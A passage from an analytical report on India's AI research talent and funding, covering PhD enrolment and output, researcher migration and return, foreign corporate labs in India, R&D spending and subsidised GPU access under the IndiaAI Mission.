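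The end of the MPhil, a shorter research degree that India discontinued under its 2020 education policy, may also have contributed to the rise in PhD enrolment. In Pavithra's figures, MPhil enrolment fell from 23,934 in 2019–20 to 2,086 in 2023–24. If every lost MPhil place had become a PhD place, the switch would account for about 15% of the rise in PhD enrolment since 2019–20. The share could be somewhat higher, because PhD students stay enrolled longer and so their numbers build up.

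The slow years before the jump probably explain more, because campuses closed during the Covid-19 pandemic and many people may have postponed a PhD. If enrolment had kept growing at its earlier rate of 11.7%, it would have reached about 315,000 in 2023–24, and the actual figure is only 9% higher. Most of the increase is probably real, but 27% a year exaggerates the pace. The nine-year average of 12.7%, at which the number of students doubles in about six years, is a better guide. Some doubt remains because institutions report their own numbers, and a large university could add thousands by starting to include students at its affiliated research centres, without any change in the response rate.

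PhD enrolment has also grown in subjects broadly related to AI. India had 80,284 PhD students in science in 2023–24, up 77% from about 45,000 two years earlier. Few of them study AI, but the ministry's science category includes mathematics, which much AI research relies on.

Higher enrolment will take several years to produce more graduates, and most of the students who joined in 2023–24 will finish near the end of the decade. If India keeps awarding one degree for every 6.5 students, enrolment of 344,000 would eventually yield about 53,000 PhDs a year. The increase will appear late in the official data. In Times Higher Education's *Indian higher education enrolment reaches new record high* (2026), higher-education consultant Rahul Choudaha said that figures almost three years old are "a historical record" and no longer a planning tool.

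### The claim of fewer than 500 AI PhDs a year

The most quoted number on India's AI researchers comes from one sentence in NITI Aayog's 2025 roadmap for AI jobs, which puts India's output at fewer than 500 "AI-related" PhDs a year, behind China, the United States and some smaller economies. The roadmap doesn't define "AI-related" or give a year or method for the figure. Its bibliography consists mainly of news stories and industry reports, with nothing specifically on doctoral degrees. The trade site telecomlive repeated the figure in *India must boost AI education or risk falling behind, warns NITI Aayog*, also without a method, and such repetition can make one estimate look like several.

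Five hundred is 1.5% of the PhDs India awarded in 2021–22 and 8% of those in engineering and technology. If a quarter of the engineering PhDs were in computing, 500 would be about a third of the computing PhDs, which is a believable share for AI. But a definition that included AI applied to medicine, farming or language could give a much larger number.

No comparable count exists for the United States or China. The roadmap gives no figure for either country, and nobody can apply NITI Aayog's method elsewhere without a definition of what it counts. The ranking may well be right, but the roadmap doesn't provide the evidence for it.

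Totals for all subjects are easier to compare. US institutions awarded 58,131 research doctorates in 2024, up 0.6% from 2023, according to NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering. India's total for 2021–22 was 56% of that. Because India has about four times as many people, the United States awards roughly seven times as many doctorates per head. CSET found a wider gap in engineering, with India producing fewer than a third as many PhDs as the United States. But CSET's data are old, and India's doctoral system has grown much faster than America's since then.

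An older article in the Indian technology publication FactorDaily came closer to comparing countries' AI researchers. It used a count of PhD-level AI researchers on LinkedIn and concluded that India had the fewest per head of any major economy. The method undercounted China, where fewer people use LinkedIn. A better count would search the titles and abstracts of theses in each country for the same list of AI terms, though the result would still depend on the terms chosen.

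### How many Indian AI authors hold a PhD

Another approach is to look at the education of people who already produce AI work. The firm Zeki records the degrees of AI authors and inventors, and India has the second-highest number of them in its data. Stanford HAI reported that 18.5% of those in India held a PhD in 2025, compared with 42.0% in the United States and 51.1% in the United Kingdom. Of the 21 countries in the data, only Brazil had a lower share. India also had the highest share whose top degree was a bachelor's, at 33.8%, compared with 12.5% in the United States.

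Multiplying each country's total by its share gives the approximate number of AI authors and inventors with a PhD:

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Share with a PhD | Approximate number with a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 42.0% | 92,600 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 51.1% | 17,600 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 25.8% | 12,500 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 36.6% | 11,500 |
| India | 50,460 | 18.5% | 9,300 |

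India ranks second in Zeki's count of AI authors and inventors but fifth when the count includes only those with a PhD, and it would rank lower still if Zeki covered China. The United States has about four times as many AI authors and inventors as India but ten times as many with a PhD.

NITI Aayog's figure of fewer than 500 a year looks either narrowly defined or too low, even though some of the 9,300 people earned their doctorates abroad or in other subjects, such as physics, and moved into AI later. At 500 a year, India would have needed almost 19 years to train that many, even if none had left the country or the field.

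The 18.5% may understate research training because doctoral students who have published but not yet graduated appear in the data with a bachelor's or master's degree. A country whose PhD enrolment has recently jumped would have many such students, and its share of PhD holders could rise within a few years even if the same people do the work.

### Supervisors, pay and fellowships

The number of teachers who could supervise doctoral students has not kept up with PhD enrolment. India's higher-education teaching staff grew 17.6% between 2014–15 and 2023–24, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Higher Education Sector* (2026), while the number of PhD students almost tripled. There were about 13 teachers for each PhD student at the start of that period and five at the end. Most of these teachers work in colleges and never supervise a PhD, so the load on those who do is much heavier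 than the ratio indicates.

About a third of the approved teaching posts in India's centrally funded universities and institutes are empty, according to an analysis by SBI Research, the State Bank of India's research unit, reported in Prokerala's *Higher education expands sharply in India, women's participation rises* (2026). These institutions include the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), where much of the country's advanced engineering research takes place. The shortage perpetuates itself, because universities recruit their teachers largely from people with PhDs, and fewer teachers can train fewer PhD students. AI departments also have to compete with technology companies for candidates.

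NITI Aayog identified a related bottleneck: a handful of leading institutions offer most of the AI degrees, and most engineering and science colleges have no AI department or structured AI curriculum. Students at those colleges may never meet an AI researcher, so they are less likely to think of becoming one. Its roadmap recommends more fellowships, AI departments that work with other disciplines, and flexible doctoral programmes for people already in the technology industry. Flexible programmes would draw on India's large AI workforce and let engineers train as researchers without giving up their salaries.

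Lost salary is a serious obstacle to doing a PhD. Since 2023 the standard government research fellowship has paid 37,000 rupees a month for two years and 42,000 afterwards, excluding housing allowance. The Prime Minister's Research Fellowship, created in 2018 to attract strong graduates to PhDs at the IITs and similar institutions, pays 70,000 rupees a month at first, rising to 80,000. An engineer who could earn two million rupees a year in industry would receive 2.4 million over a five-year PhD on the standard fellowship, or 4.5 million on the Prime Minister's, instead of 10 million. The Prime Minister's fellowship therefore closes just over a quarter of the gap between the standard fellowship and the industry salary. An engineer with a lower-paid job gives up much less, so stipends are least effective at attracting the people AI companies want most.

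In February 2025 the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, promised 10,000 Prime Minister's fellowships over five years for technology research at the IITs and the Indian Institute of Science. That would be 2,000 a year, twice as many as the government planned in 2018. The fellowships cover technology in general, so only some fellows will work on AI.

The IndiaAI Mission has a fellowship for AI students, with a target of 500 PhD scholars. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) wrote that the government "is supporting 500 PhD scholars", along with 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. But two months earlier, NITI Aayog had put the PhD fellowship at only 100 places a year. At that pace, the mission could have funded at most about 200 PhD scholars by the end of 2025, since the government approved it in March 2024. The 500 is therefore more likely to be the target than the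 number of scholars who had received money. The government gave no separate figure for the latter.

If all 500 places go to people who would not otherwise have taken a PhD, at 100 a year they would raise India's yearly output, as estimated by NITI Aayog, by at least a fifth. If they go mostly to students who would have enrolled anyway, the fellowship improves their pay and perhaps their chance of finishing, but adds few researchers. The mission's other training is further from research. It has set up 27 laboratories in smaller cities that teach data annotation, data cleaning and applied data science, and has approved more at 174 vocational institutes and polytechnics. These skills are useful for AI labour, and the courses will have far more places than the doctoral fellowship.

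### Whether a PhD count is still a good benchmark

One objection to counting PhDs is that people without them do much of the important work in AI. Alec Radford had no doctorate when he was first author of the 2018 OpenAI paper that introduced GPT, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. In Zeki's data, most AI authors and inventors in the United States have no PhD, and Germany, a strong research country, has a lower share of PhD holders than most of its neighbours.

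But PhD holders are a tiny part of any country's population, and in the United States they are 42% of AI authors and inventors, so the degree plainly has some connection with the work. Some authors without a PhD are also students or junior staff on teams that PhD holders lead. Radford learned alongside experienced researchers at a well-funded laboratory, and India has few places where an engineer can do the same. Where companies do little basic research, universities have to provide most of the training, so the PhD count is probably a better indicator for India than for the United States. Indian AI companies do not yet offer much of an alternative. Outlook Business reported that only two of the 20 best-funded have a founder with a PhD.

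A newer objection is that the number of trained researchers matters less because AI systems now do a growing share of research. If an AI agent can run in a day the experiments that once took a doctoral student a month, a country with few PhDs and plenty of computing power could produce more research than one with many PhDs.

Even as AI takes over more of the coding and testing, someone has to notice when an experiment does not support the conclusion drawn from it, and doctoral students spend years learning to do that. This judgment becomes a larger part of a researcher's work, and one person who has it can direct many more experiments. As a result, the number of PhDs will become a less reliable predictor of how much research a country produces, while computing power will become a more reliable one.

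A student who started a PhD in India in 2026 will probably finish after 2030, by which time the field may work very differently. What India teaches these students, and whether they train on current AI systems, may matter as much as how many there are.

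## Researchers who leave, return or work for foreign companies in India

India can lose the research of people it has trained in two ways. Some emigrate, and a foreign university or company gets their papers, inventions and teaching. Others stay but work for a foreign company, which chooses the problems and owns the results. Migration statistics cover only the first group, so they include a machine-learning graduate from Bengaluru who joins Google in California but not a classmate who joins Google in Bengaluru, although Google owns the work of both.

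### LinkedIn's migration figures

LinkedIn calculates migration from its members' profiles. When a member changes location from Pune to London, LinkedIn records a departure from India and an arrival in Britain. To measure AI migration, it subtracts departures from arrivals among members with AI skills or AI jobs, then divides the result by the total number of LinkedIn members in the country.

India's figure for 2023 was −0.76 per 10,000 members, the lowest of the 31 places charted in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. For 2024 it was −1.55, second lowest after Israel, according to the 2025 edition. It eased to −1.28 in 2025.

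Most of the apparent doubling of India's loss in one year probably comes from a change in LinkedIn's definition of AI talent. LinkedIn divides the net loss of AI talent by all its members, not only those in AI. If it counts more people as AI talent, more of the people who emigrate count too, so the measured loss grows even if migration doesn't change. LinkedIn's older definition put AI talent at 0.42% of Indian members in 2023. The newer one gives about 0.46% even for 2019, so it must be much wider.

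Dividing by the number of AI members instead removes most of this effect:

| Year | Net migration per 10,000 LinkedIn members | AI talent as a share of members | Net loss per 10,000 AI members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −0.76 | 0.42% | About 180 |
| 2024 | −1.55 | About 0.9% | About 170 |
| 2025 | −1.28 | 1.01% | About 130 |

By this measure, India lost just under 2% of its AI members in both 2023 and 2024, and about 1.3% in 2025. New entrants easily made up for these losses, since the share of Indian members with AI skills grew by about 14% a year.

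The 2025 figure is the least certain. Stanford HAI printed two charts of that year's migration, and they disagree for several countries, including Luxembourg, which has 5.23 in one and 7.76 in the other. India appears only in the second. LinkedIn covers less than 40% of India's workforce, according to *LinkedIn data*, a note on the OECD's AI policy site. People who hope to work abroad have more reason than others to keep a profile, so the true rate of loss among all Indians with AI skills is probably lower.

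### What Zeki's −16.9 measures

Zeki's data come closer than LinkedIn's to a count of researchers. They show a net flow of −16.9 for India in 2025, the largest outflow of the 21 countries covered.

ThePrint reported this number without a unit, so a reader could take it for a percentage or for thousands of people. Stanford HAI labels it a 12-month rolling average of the number of people. Every value in the chart is also a whole number divided by 12, to two decimal places, and India's exact figure, −16.92, is −203/12. The figure is therefore almost certainly a monthly average, which would mean India had a net loss of about 203 AI authors and inventors over twelve months.

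India's outflow is 0.4% of the 50,460 people Zeki found there. It is the largest mainly because India's pool is large. On the same reading, Singapore lost 31 people, or 0.47% of its pool, and Israel lost 23, or 0.44%. Canada had the second-largest outflow, 85 people, but that was less than 0.3% of its pool.

Recent losses may be larger than these figures, because people often take months to update their profiles after a move, and Zeki counts them at their last known residence until they do.

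### How a small net loss can hide a large one

A net flow of −203 could mean that 250 people left and 47 arrived, or that 2,000 left and 1,797 arrived. The net figure also gives every person the same weight.

The published net migration rate is the same whether a country loses leading researchers or beginners. Suppose a country has 50,000 AI authors, and 1,000 of them do the work that others build on. If 900 authors leave in a year and 700 arrive, the net loss is 200, or 0.4%. But if 120 of those who leave and only 20 of those who arrive belong to the leading group, the country has lost a tenth of its leading researchers.

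India probably loses a larger share of its top AI researchers than of the rest. Suri found that most of the top researchers worked abroad, and AI Spectrum India (2026) argued that India is still a net exporter of the few people who design frontier systems, but gave no count of them.

The data may also miss some of the most important departures, because Zeki assigns people to countries by their work experience. A student who finishes a bachelor's degree in Chennai, goes straight to a doctorate at Stanford and publishes a first paper there may be counted as an American author and never as a loss to India. Many Indian researchers abroad took this route, so the net flow is best read as the movement of people who had already started their careers.

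### How many researchers come back

The most detailed evidence on researchers returning to India covers all fields of science. In *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers*, Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers, to reconstruct the careers of 157,470 people who had published from an Indian institution.

Their method follows the addresses that authors give on their papers. They kept authors with between 10 and 200 papers and put each person's papers in order of date. They recorded a move when two papers in a row carried the same new institution, which keeps most short visits out of the count. Then they looked at the 97,308 researchers who had begun their careers in India:

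| Career path | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never moved abroad | 70,263 | 72.2% |
| Moved abroad, with no recorded return | 19,731 | 20.3% |
| Moved abroad and returned | 7,314 | 7.5% |

Of the 27,045 researchers who moved abroad, 27% came back. The rate was between 26% and 28% whether they first moved to the United States, the European Union or other rich countries. Researchers typically left about seven years after their first paper, and those who returned did so 12 to 14 years after it.

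The 27% is a minimum, because someone who left in 2023 has had little time to return. People who come home to a company job and stop publishing also look as if they had stayed abroad.

A larger problem is that the sample omits a common way of returning. Siraj and colleagues excluded about 60,000 people who began publishing abroad and later had an Indian address, more than eight times the number of recorded returnees. This group includes foreigners who worked in India, but also Indians who earned a doctorate abroad and came home to teach. The 27% therefore describes people who started their research careers in India, and the rate for students who leave straight after a first degree could be quite different.

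Most researchers who start in India stay there, but Siraj and colleagues found that those who leave come disproportionately from the Indian Institute of Science, the IITs and similar government-funded institutions, where India spends the most on training each researcher.

### Whether moving abroad makes research better

Researchers who moved abroad received more citations afterwards than those who stayed. To make the comparison fairer, Siraj and colleagues grouped researchers by their citations per paper per year seven years into their careers, the usual time of leaving, and compared movers with stayers in the same group. In the group with the fewest citations, those who went to the United States later had 32% more citations per paper than stayers at the same career stage. In the two higher groups, movers had 7% to 13% more. Eight of the nine comparisons were statistically significant. Movers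 did not consistently publish more papers.

One explanation is that better laboratories and colleagues improve people's work. Another is that foreign universities choose people who would have done well anywhere. Matching researchers on earlier citations removes only part of this selection effect, because a hiring committee also sees recommendation letters, unpublished results and ambition. About half of the movers had also already left by the seventh year, when they were matched, so their "starting" citations may include some benefit from being abroad.

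Researchers who move abroad may also be cited more without any change in the quality of their work, since researchers tend to cite people they know and movers get to know more people abroad. About 85% of movers' co-authors worked outside India around the time of the move, compared with 52% for researchers who never left. The 52% figure seems high, given CSET's finding that Indian AI researchers collaborate abroad less than their peers elsewhere, so the gap between the two groups is more reliable than either figure.

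For India the most useful question is whether people who come back keep the advantage. This could not be tested in the study because OpenAlex has yearly citation counts only from 2012, which left too few returnees to analyse separately. There is better evidence that returnees keep their foreign contacts, as their share of foreign co-authors stayed 32 to 40 percentage points above that of people who never left.

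Researchers who settled abroad also kept ties with India, where between 11% and 17% of their co-authors worked. Siraj and colleagues cite earlier work by Agrawal and others, who found that emigration on average reduced access to knowledge for inventors who stayed in India, but that links with emigrants were especially valuable for the country's most highly cited inventions.

### Fewer moves to the United States

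The United States has been the main destination for Indian AI researchers, but its pull has weakened. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017 and 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The report's chart shows net flow, however, which also falls when more people leave. Net inflow dropped from a monthly average of 324.6 people in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, though late profile updates may exaggerate the latest fall.

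India's net loss of AI talent was much smaller in 2025 than a few years earlier, and America's net gain also shrank. India still lost about 203 more people than it gained that year, though Stanford HAI describes it as changing "from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent".

New American visa costs took effect too late in 2025 to explain much of this change. That September, President Donald Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new worker they brought in on an H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled staff, which had previously cost a few thousand dollars. Indians receive about 70% of these visas. The order was to last a year unless he extended it.

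The charge also affects AI labour more than research. It applies mainly to people hired from outside the United States, and American officials soon exempted most foreign students who take a job there after graduating. It became far more expensive for a company to move a software engineer from Hyderabad to Seattle, but not for a laboratory in California to hire an Indian who finishes a doctorate at Stanford. Hiring a researcher with a PhD from an Indian university also became more expensive, but an employer that pays a leading AI researcher several hundred thousand dollars a year may accept the cost.

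When visa costs rise, the cheapest option for a foreign company with offices in India is to hire the same engineer in Bengaluru. Higher visa costs can therefore reduce emigration while increasing the number of Indians who work for foreign companies in India.

### Schemes to bring researchers back

Two Indian government programmes for scientists abroad, neither specific to AI, predate the American change. The Ramanujan Fellowship pays scientists under 40 who work abroad to come to an Indian institution for five years. The VAIBHAV fellowship, which opened in 2023, pays researchers of Indian origin to spend up to two months a year at an Indian institution for up to three years.

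A Ramanujan fellow lives in India and can supervise students, but the fellowship does not guarantee a permanent post when it ends. A VAIBHAV fellow keeps a job abroad and visits for two months a year, which is too little time to run a laboratory, so the scheme mostly strengthens contacts. That may still be good value, because contacts are the clearest benefit that returnees bring home.

China's Young Thousand Talents programme offers some guidance on what works, since it gave money to scientists personally as well as for their research. Scientists who return also need equipment, students and a salary that bears some relation to the one they gave up, and a fellowship provides only part of this.

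There is no good evidence that returns to India have risen. LinkedIn and Zeki don't count returning Indians separately, and the arrivals they do count may include foreigners and employees on transfers. Stanford HAI found that both inflows and outflows of AI talent had recently declined across countries. A fall in departures therefore explains India's smaller loss of talent better than a rise in returns.

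A real rise in returns would also be slow to appear. If people still usually return five to seven years after leaving, most of those who left in 2025 and come back will do so after 2030. Statisticians could test for a rise by measuring the share of each year's leavers who return within five years. If that share were higher for people who left in 2020 than for those who left in 2015, the rate of return would have risen, whatever had happened to the number of departures.

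### What foreign companies do in India

Foreign companies run both research laboratories and global capability centres in India, and people often confuse the two. Researchers at the laboratories look for new methods and usually publish much of what they find. Global capability centres do other work for the parent company, from payroll to software design.

Microsoft's India Development Center, which opened in Hyderabad in 1998, employs thousands of engineers who build and maintain its products. Microsoft Research India, which opened in Bengaluru in 2005, is far smaller, and its staff publish at the same conferences as university researchers.

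The laboratory's DiskANN system, from 2019, is a good example of original research. Search engines and AI systems often represent each document as a long list of numbers and look for the lists closest to a query. The fastest methods kept all the lists in main memory, which is expensive when there are a billion of them. DiskANN keeps most of the data on a cheaper solid-state drive and links similar items in a network, so a search reads only a few parts of the drive. It could search a billion items on one machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Microsoft published the method and released the code, and other database developers have since built on it.

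Google opened an AI research laboratory in Bengaluru in 2019. Its researchers developed MuRIL, a language model for Indian languages that could also handle Hindi or Tamil written in Latin letters. Google released the model for anyone to use. Google and the Indian Institute of Science also started Project Vaani, which collects speech recordings from across India's districts and makes them freely available.

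These results are easier for India to use than the work of a typical capability centre, because anyone in India can build on a published method. The parent company still owns any patents, and a method it keeps secret adds to Indian knowledge only through the people who worked on it.

The size of the capability-centre workforce is therefore weak evidence of research. The centres' demand for AI skills is not much better, since a centre may want them to run a customer chatbot. Better evidence would be the number of staff who publish, and whether the Indian team chooses its own problems or receives them from headquarters.

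### Whether foreign laboratories train researchers or absorb them

Supporters of the laboratories argue that the labs teach research to people who could not easily learn it elsewhere in India. Microsoft Research India takes recent graduates for one or two years of supervised research, and Google has run a similar programme. India has few such alternatives to a PhD. Some staff later take their skills to Indian organisations. Pratyush Kumar, who founded Sarvam with Vivek Raghavan, had worked at Microsoft Research. Karya, an Indian organisation that pays rural workers to produce language data, began as a project at Microsoft Research India.

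Critics argue that foreign companies' laboratories in India take researchers the country needs elsewhere. Universities cannot match the laboratories' pay and already have many unfilled teaching posts. If India really produces fewer than 500 AI PhDs a year, even a modest number of company hires takes a noticeable share. Many of the young graduates whom the laboratories train then leave for doctorates abroad.

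How a foreign company's laboratory in India affects the country's research depends on what its staff would otherwise have done. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 people with PhDs, of whom 70 would have emigrated and 30 would have taught at Indian universities. The laboratory gives India 70 more resident researchers but leaves its universities with 30 fewer teachers. If each teacher would have supervised one student to a PhD every two years, the universities produce 15 fewer PhDs a year.

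Suppose the laboratory also trains 40 young graduates a year, and 30 of them go abroad for a doctorate. If they return at the 27% rate that Siraj and colleagues found, about eight come back. With the ten who never left, India keeps 18, slightly more than the 15 PhDs it gave up, although the ten who stayed have less training. If half the staff would otherwise have taught, India would give up 25 PhDs a year and the training would no longer make up for the loss, but it would still have 50 researchers who might have emigrated.

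The case for the laboratories is strongest for people with a real offer abroad, and anyone Microsoft or Google would hire to do research is likely to have one. The laboratories' work is also mostly public. For both reasons, they are probably a net gain to Indian research, even though foreign companies own them.

The case for capability centres is weaker. Most of their staff were never likely to become researchers, so the centres take few people away from research, but they also train few researchers. The harm to research is greatest when a centre hires someone with a doctorate to maintain the parent company's systems. That person stays in India and still counts as AI talent there, but no longer does research.

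Joint appointments would reduce the conflict between companies and universities. A researcher who works three days a week for a company and keeps a university post can still supervise PhD students, who gain access to problems and equipment that the university lacks. The company would have to let them publish, which is easier for a laboratory like Microsoft's than for a centre that works on confidential products.

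## Research money and computing power

Researchers who stay in India or return to it need salaries, equipment and, in AI, access to large numbers of chips. Spending on these is a leading indicator, a figure that changes before the outcome it helps to predict. Government grants pay for work that is published two or three years later, and patents take longer. In South Korea, research spending rose decades before the number of papers caught up.

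Official statistics give much less advance notice because they appear late. India's science department published its spending figures for fiscal 2023–24 in July 2026. Budgets and chip allocations come out sooner, but they show only what the government intends to provide, and ministries often spend much less than planned.

### Research intensity

India spent 0.84% of its GDP on research and development (R&D) in 2023–24, according to *S&T Indicators Tables* (2026) from NSTMIS, the department's statistics unit. The long-quoted figure of 0.64% was for 2020–21. NSTMIS's figures of 0.87% for 2024–25 and 0.90% for 2025–26 are projections based on recent growth rates.

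| Country | R&D as share of GDP, 2023 | Total R&D, billion dollars | R&D per researcher, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (2023–24) | 0.84% | 121 | About 238,000 |
| China | 2.58% | 916 | About 305,000 |
| South Korea | 4.94% | 147 | About 299,000 |
| United States | 3.45% | 952 | About 566,000 |

The dollar figures adjust for differences in price levels. The last column divides each country's spending by its number of full-time-equivalent researchers; the US researcher count is from 2022. China has since moved further ahead, with research intensity reaching 2.7% in 2024 and total spending passing America's, according to *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank.

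*Research and Development Statistics At a Glance 2025-26* (NSTMIS, 2026) describes India's R&D spending, at 0.84% of GDP, as an all-time high. Its tables show the same share for 2008–09, so spending has returned to that level after falling over the following twelve years.

Nearly all of the recovery came in one year. Between 2020–21 and 2021–22, total R&D spending rose 53%, from 1.27 trillion to 1.95 trillion rupees. Business spending rose 65%, and university spending more than doubled. In *India's R&D Boom Is Part Statistics, Part Reality* (The India Forum, 2026), Sunil Mani and Anurag Anand attributed part of the business increase to wider survey coverage, though they accepted that companies do spend more. The pandemic had also depressed spending in the starting year. The next two years are a better guide to the current trend. From 2021–22 to 2023–24, R&D spending grew 12% a year, but GDP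 grew almost as fast, so R&D rose only from 0.83% to 0.84% of GDP.

The official figures probably also miss a great deal of research done in India by foreign-owned companies. American multinationals reported spending 650 billion rupees on R&D in India in 2018, while the Indian survey found only 61 billion for all foreign multinationals in 2017–18, according to *Transforming India's R&D Statistics*, a summary by Sanskriti IAS, a coaching school for civil-service exams. Adding the difference would have raised India's research intensity by about 0.3 percentage points, to nearly 1%. The gap has probably not closed, since the survey found 129 billion rupees for foreign multinationals in 2023–24.

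### Government and business

Four figures for the private share of Indian R&D are in circulation. Private organisations, including private universities and non-profit research bodies, accounted for 52% in 2023–24. ANI's *India R&D Spending Hits Rs 2.45 Lakh Crore; Private Sector Leads* (2026) used this definition when it reported that they had overtaken the government. Private industry alone accounted for 45%, less than the government's 48%. Business as other countries define it, which includes state-owned companies, accounted for 49%. A senior finance official, Anuradha Thakur, used 41% in August 2026, according to IANS's *India Needs More Private R&D Investment* (2026). That figure matches the business share for 2020–21.

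The 49% business share of India's R&D is the figure to compare with other countries. OECD (2026) estimates that businesses carry out 73% of R&D across the organisation's mostly rich members, and more than three-quarters in China, South Korea and the United States. Indian businesses spend 0.42% of GDP on R&D, against well over 2% in the United States, which accounts for most of the gap between the two countries' total R&D spending as a share of GDP.

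Little of India's business R&D is in computing. Transport and pharmaceutical companies account for 59% of private industry's R&D spending. Information-technology companies spent 96 billion rupees on R&D in 2023–24, which was only 1.4% of their sales but 51% more than a year earlier. Only 17 Indian companies are among the world's 2,000 largest corporate R&D spenders, compared with 674 American and 525 Chinese companies, according to the Institute for Competitiveness' *Missing Inflexion Point*. If Kim and Lee are right that corporate research is the main source of patents, having so few large R&D spenders will limit the number of patents India produces for years.

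### Three public programmes

The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.3 billion at the time) over five years. Computing gets the largest share, 45.6 billion rupees or 44%, according to the breakdown the government gave parliament. The rest goes to startups, an innovation centre, training (including the PhD fellowships), applications, AI safety and datasets (only 2 billion rupees).

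The Anusandhan National Research Foundation, which parliament created in 2023, awards grants for research in all fields, mostly to universities and public institutes. It replaced an earlier grant agency and was also meant to involve weaker universities by pairing them with strong ones. The government promised 500 billion rupees over five years but planned to provide only 140 billion itself, with companies, state-owned enterprises and donors supplying the rest. The full amount averages 100 billion a year, about three times the 33.6 billion that all central agencies awarded in competitive project grants in 2023–24. Those grants made up 1.4% of India's R&D spending.

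The Research, Development and Innovation fund is the largest of the three, at one trillion rupees. It offers companies finance for up to half the cost of a project, without collateral and for 10 to 15 years, according to Prokerala's *India to lift R&D spending to 2 pc of GDP* (2026). The money passes through the foundation to fund managers, who choose the projects and lend cheaply or buy shares. Projects must already have shown that their technology works in a laboratory, so the fund pays for development rather than the early search for new methods. Companies may also use it to buy foreign technology, which could add nothing to Indian research.

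For each programme, India's budget papers give the amount planned before the fiscal year begins in April and a revised estimate made ten months into the year. The revised estimate is usually close to what the ministry spends.

| Programme | Fiscal year | Planned, billion rupees | Revised estimate, billion rupees | Revised as share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | 2024–25 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 31% |
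| IndiaAI Mission | 2025–26 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| National Research Foundation | 2023–24 | 20 | About 2.6 | 13% |
| Research, Development and Innovation fund | 2025–26 | 200 | About 30 | 15% |

New programmes usually start slowly, and the foundation's law took effect only two months before the end of its first year, but the IndiaAI Mission's slow start is harder to excuse. After two of its five years, its revised estimates add up to 9.7 billion rupees, or 9% of its total budget. The government then budgeted 10 billion for 2026–27, half of what it had originally budgeted for the previous year. Even if the ministry spends all of it, the mission will have used less than a fifth of its money by March 2027.

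The innovation fund is likely to affect official R&D totals well before it affects research. The science department's budget rose from 80 billion rupees in 2024–25 to 285 billion in 2025–26, almost entirely because of the fund. But money transferred to a fund manager pays for research only when a company borrows and spends it.

### Chips on offer and chips in use

AI developers train their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The IndiaAI Mission gets most of its GPUs by signing up data-centre companies, which rent theirs to approved Indian users, and it pays part of the bill. Its original target was 10,000 GPUs. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) reported that companies had committed more than 38,000 by August 2026, at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. Commercial providers often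 charge two dollars or more an hour for a high-end chip.

The government has approved little computing compared with what the 38,000 chips could supply. By August 2026 it had granted 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects, a minister told parliament, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The chips could deliver that many hours in about ten days.

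That total probably leaves out the largest users, because the minister listed 20 proposals for foundation models separately from the 237 projects. The developers of these models include Sarvam, Gnani.AI, Avataar AI and the university-led BharatGen, and they keep the intellectual property. In 2025 the government announced that Sarvam would receive 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. The government has not published how computing is split between research and model training. If the 237 projects exclude Sarvam's allocation, and Sarvam used all of it, its models took about twice as much computing as all those projects together.

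The government planned to take a stake of 1% to 2% in Sarvam in exchange for the subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the company's valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

India also has public machines outside this pool. Mehta (2026) reported in *India Expands Supercomputing to Boost AI, Weather, and Scientific Research* that the National Supercomputing Mission has installed 40 supercomputers, which serve weather forecasting and other sciences as well as AI. The government has also ordered an AI system of about 1.1 exaflops for a data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the system will have roughly the computing power of 1,100 H100 chips.

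OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that the company would have well over a million GPUs running by the end of that year. India's entire pool is less than 4% of that size and includes older and weaker chips, so Indian teams cannot compete with OpenAI on scale.

Indian teams could still do useful research with much less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, which was among the best openly available models when it was released in December 2024. Sarvam's allocation alone is more than six times that. The comparison overstates India's position, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments and the leading models have since improved. But it suggests that Indian teams have had enough computing power to develop and test new methods on mid-sized models.

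### Too little money, or money that moves slowly

The argument that India mainly lacks money starts from the small share of its GDP that goes to research. China's share is three times as large as India's, and South Korea's is almost six times as large. *Demand for Grants 2024-25 Analysis*, by the Indian legislative research group PRS, cites NITI Aayog's explanation that governments divert money to more urgent needs such as hunger and disease because research takes a long time to show results.

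After adjusting for prices, India spends nearly 80% as much per researcher as China or South Korea. It lags further behind in the number of researchers, with 354 per million people compared with 2,107 in China and 9,472 in South Korea. More money would help partly by paying for more researchers, but universities would first have to fill their vacant posts and train more PhD students.

Adjusting for local prices is also misleading for AI. A rupee buys far more of a researcher's time in India than its dollar equivalent buys in the United States, but chips cost about the same everywhere. At market exchange rates, India spends about $58,000 per researcher, a tenth of the American figure. This is a good reason to subsidise chips in particular.

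Even the subsidised price is high for a university. Eight GPUs for a month cost about 374,000 rupees, roughly the same as ten months of a new doctoral student's standard fellowship. The average competitive grant in 2023–24 was 5.5 million rupees, and it usually has to cover several years of staff, equipment and travel. Some of the chips may be idle because potential users cannot afford their share of the cost. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) also suggests there is spare capacity, although providers may be turning to foreign customers because they earn more from them.

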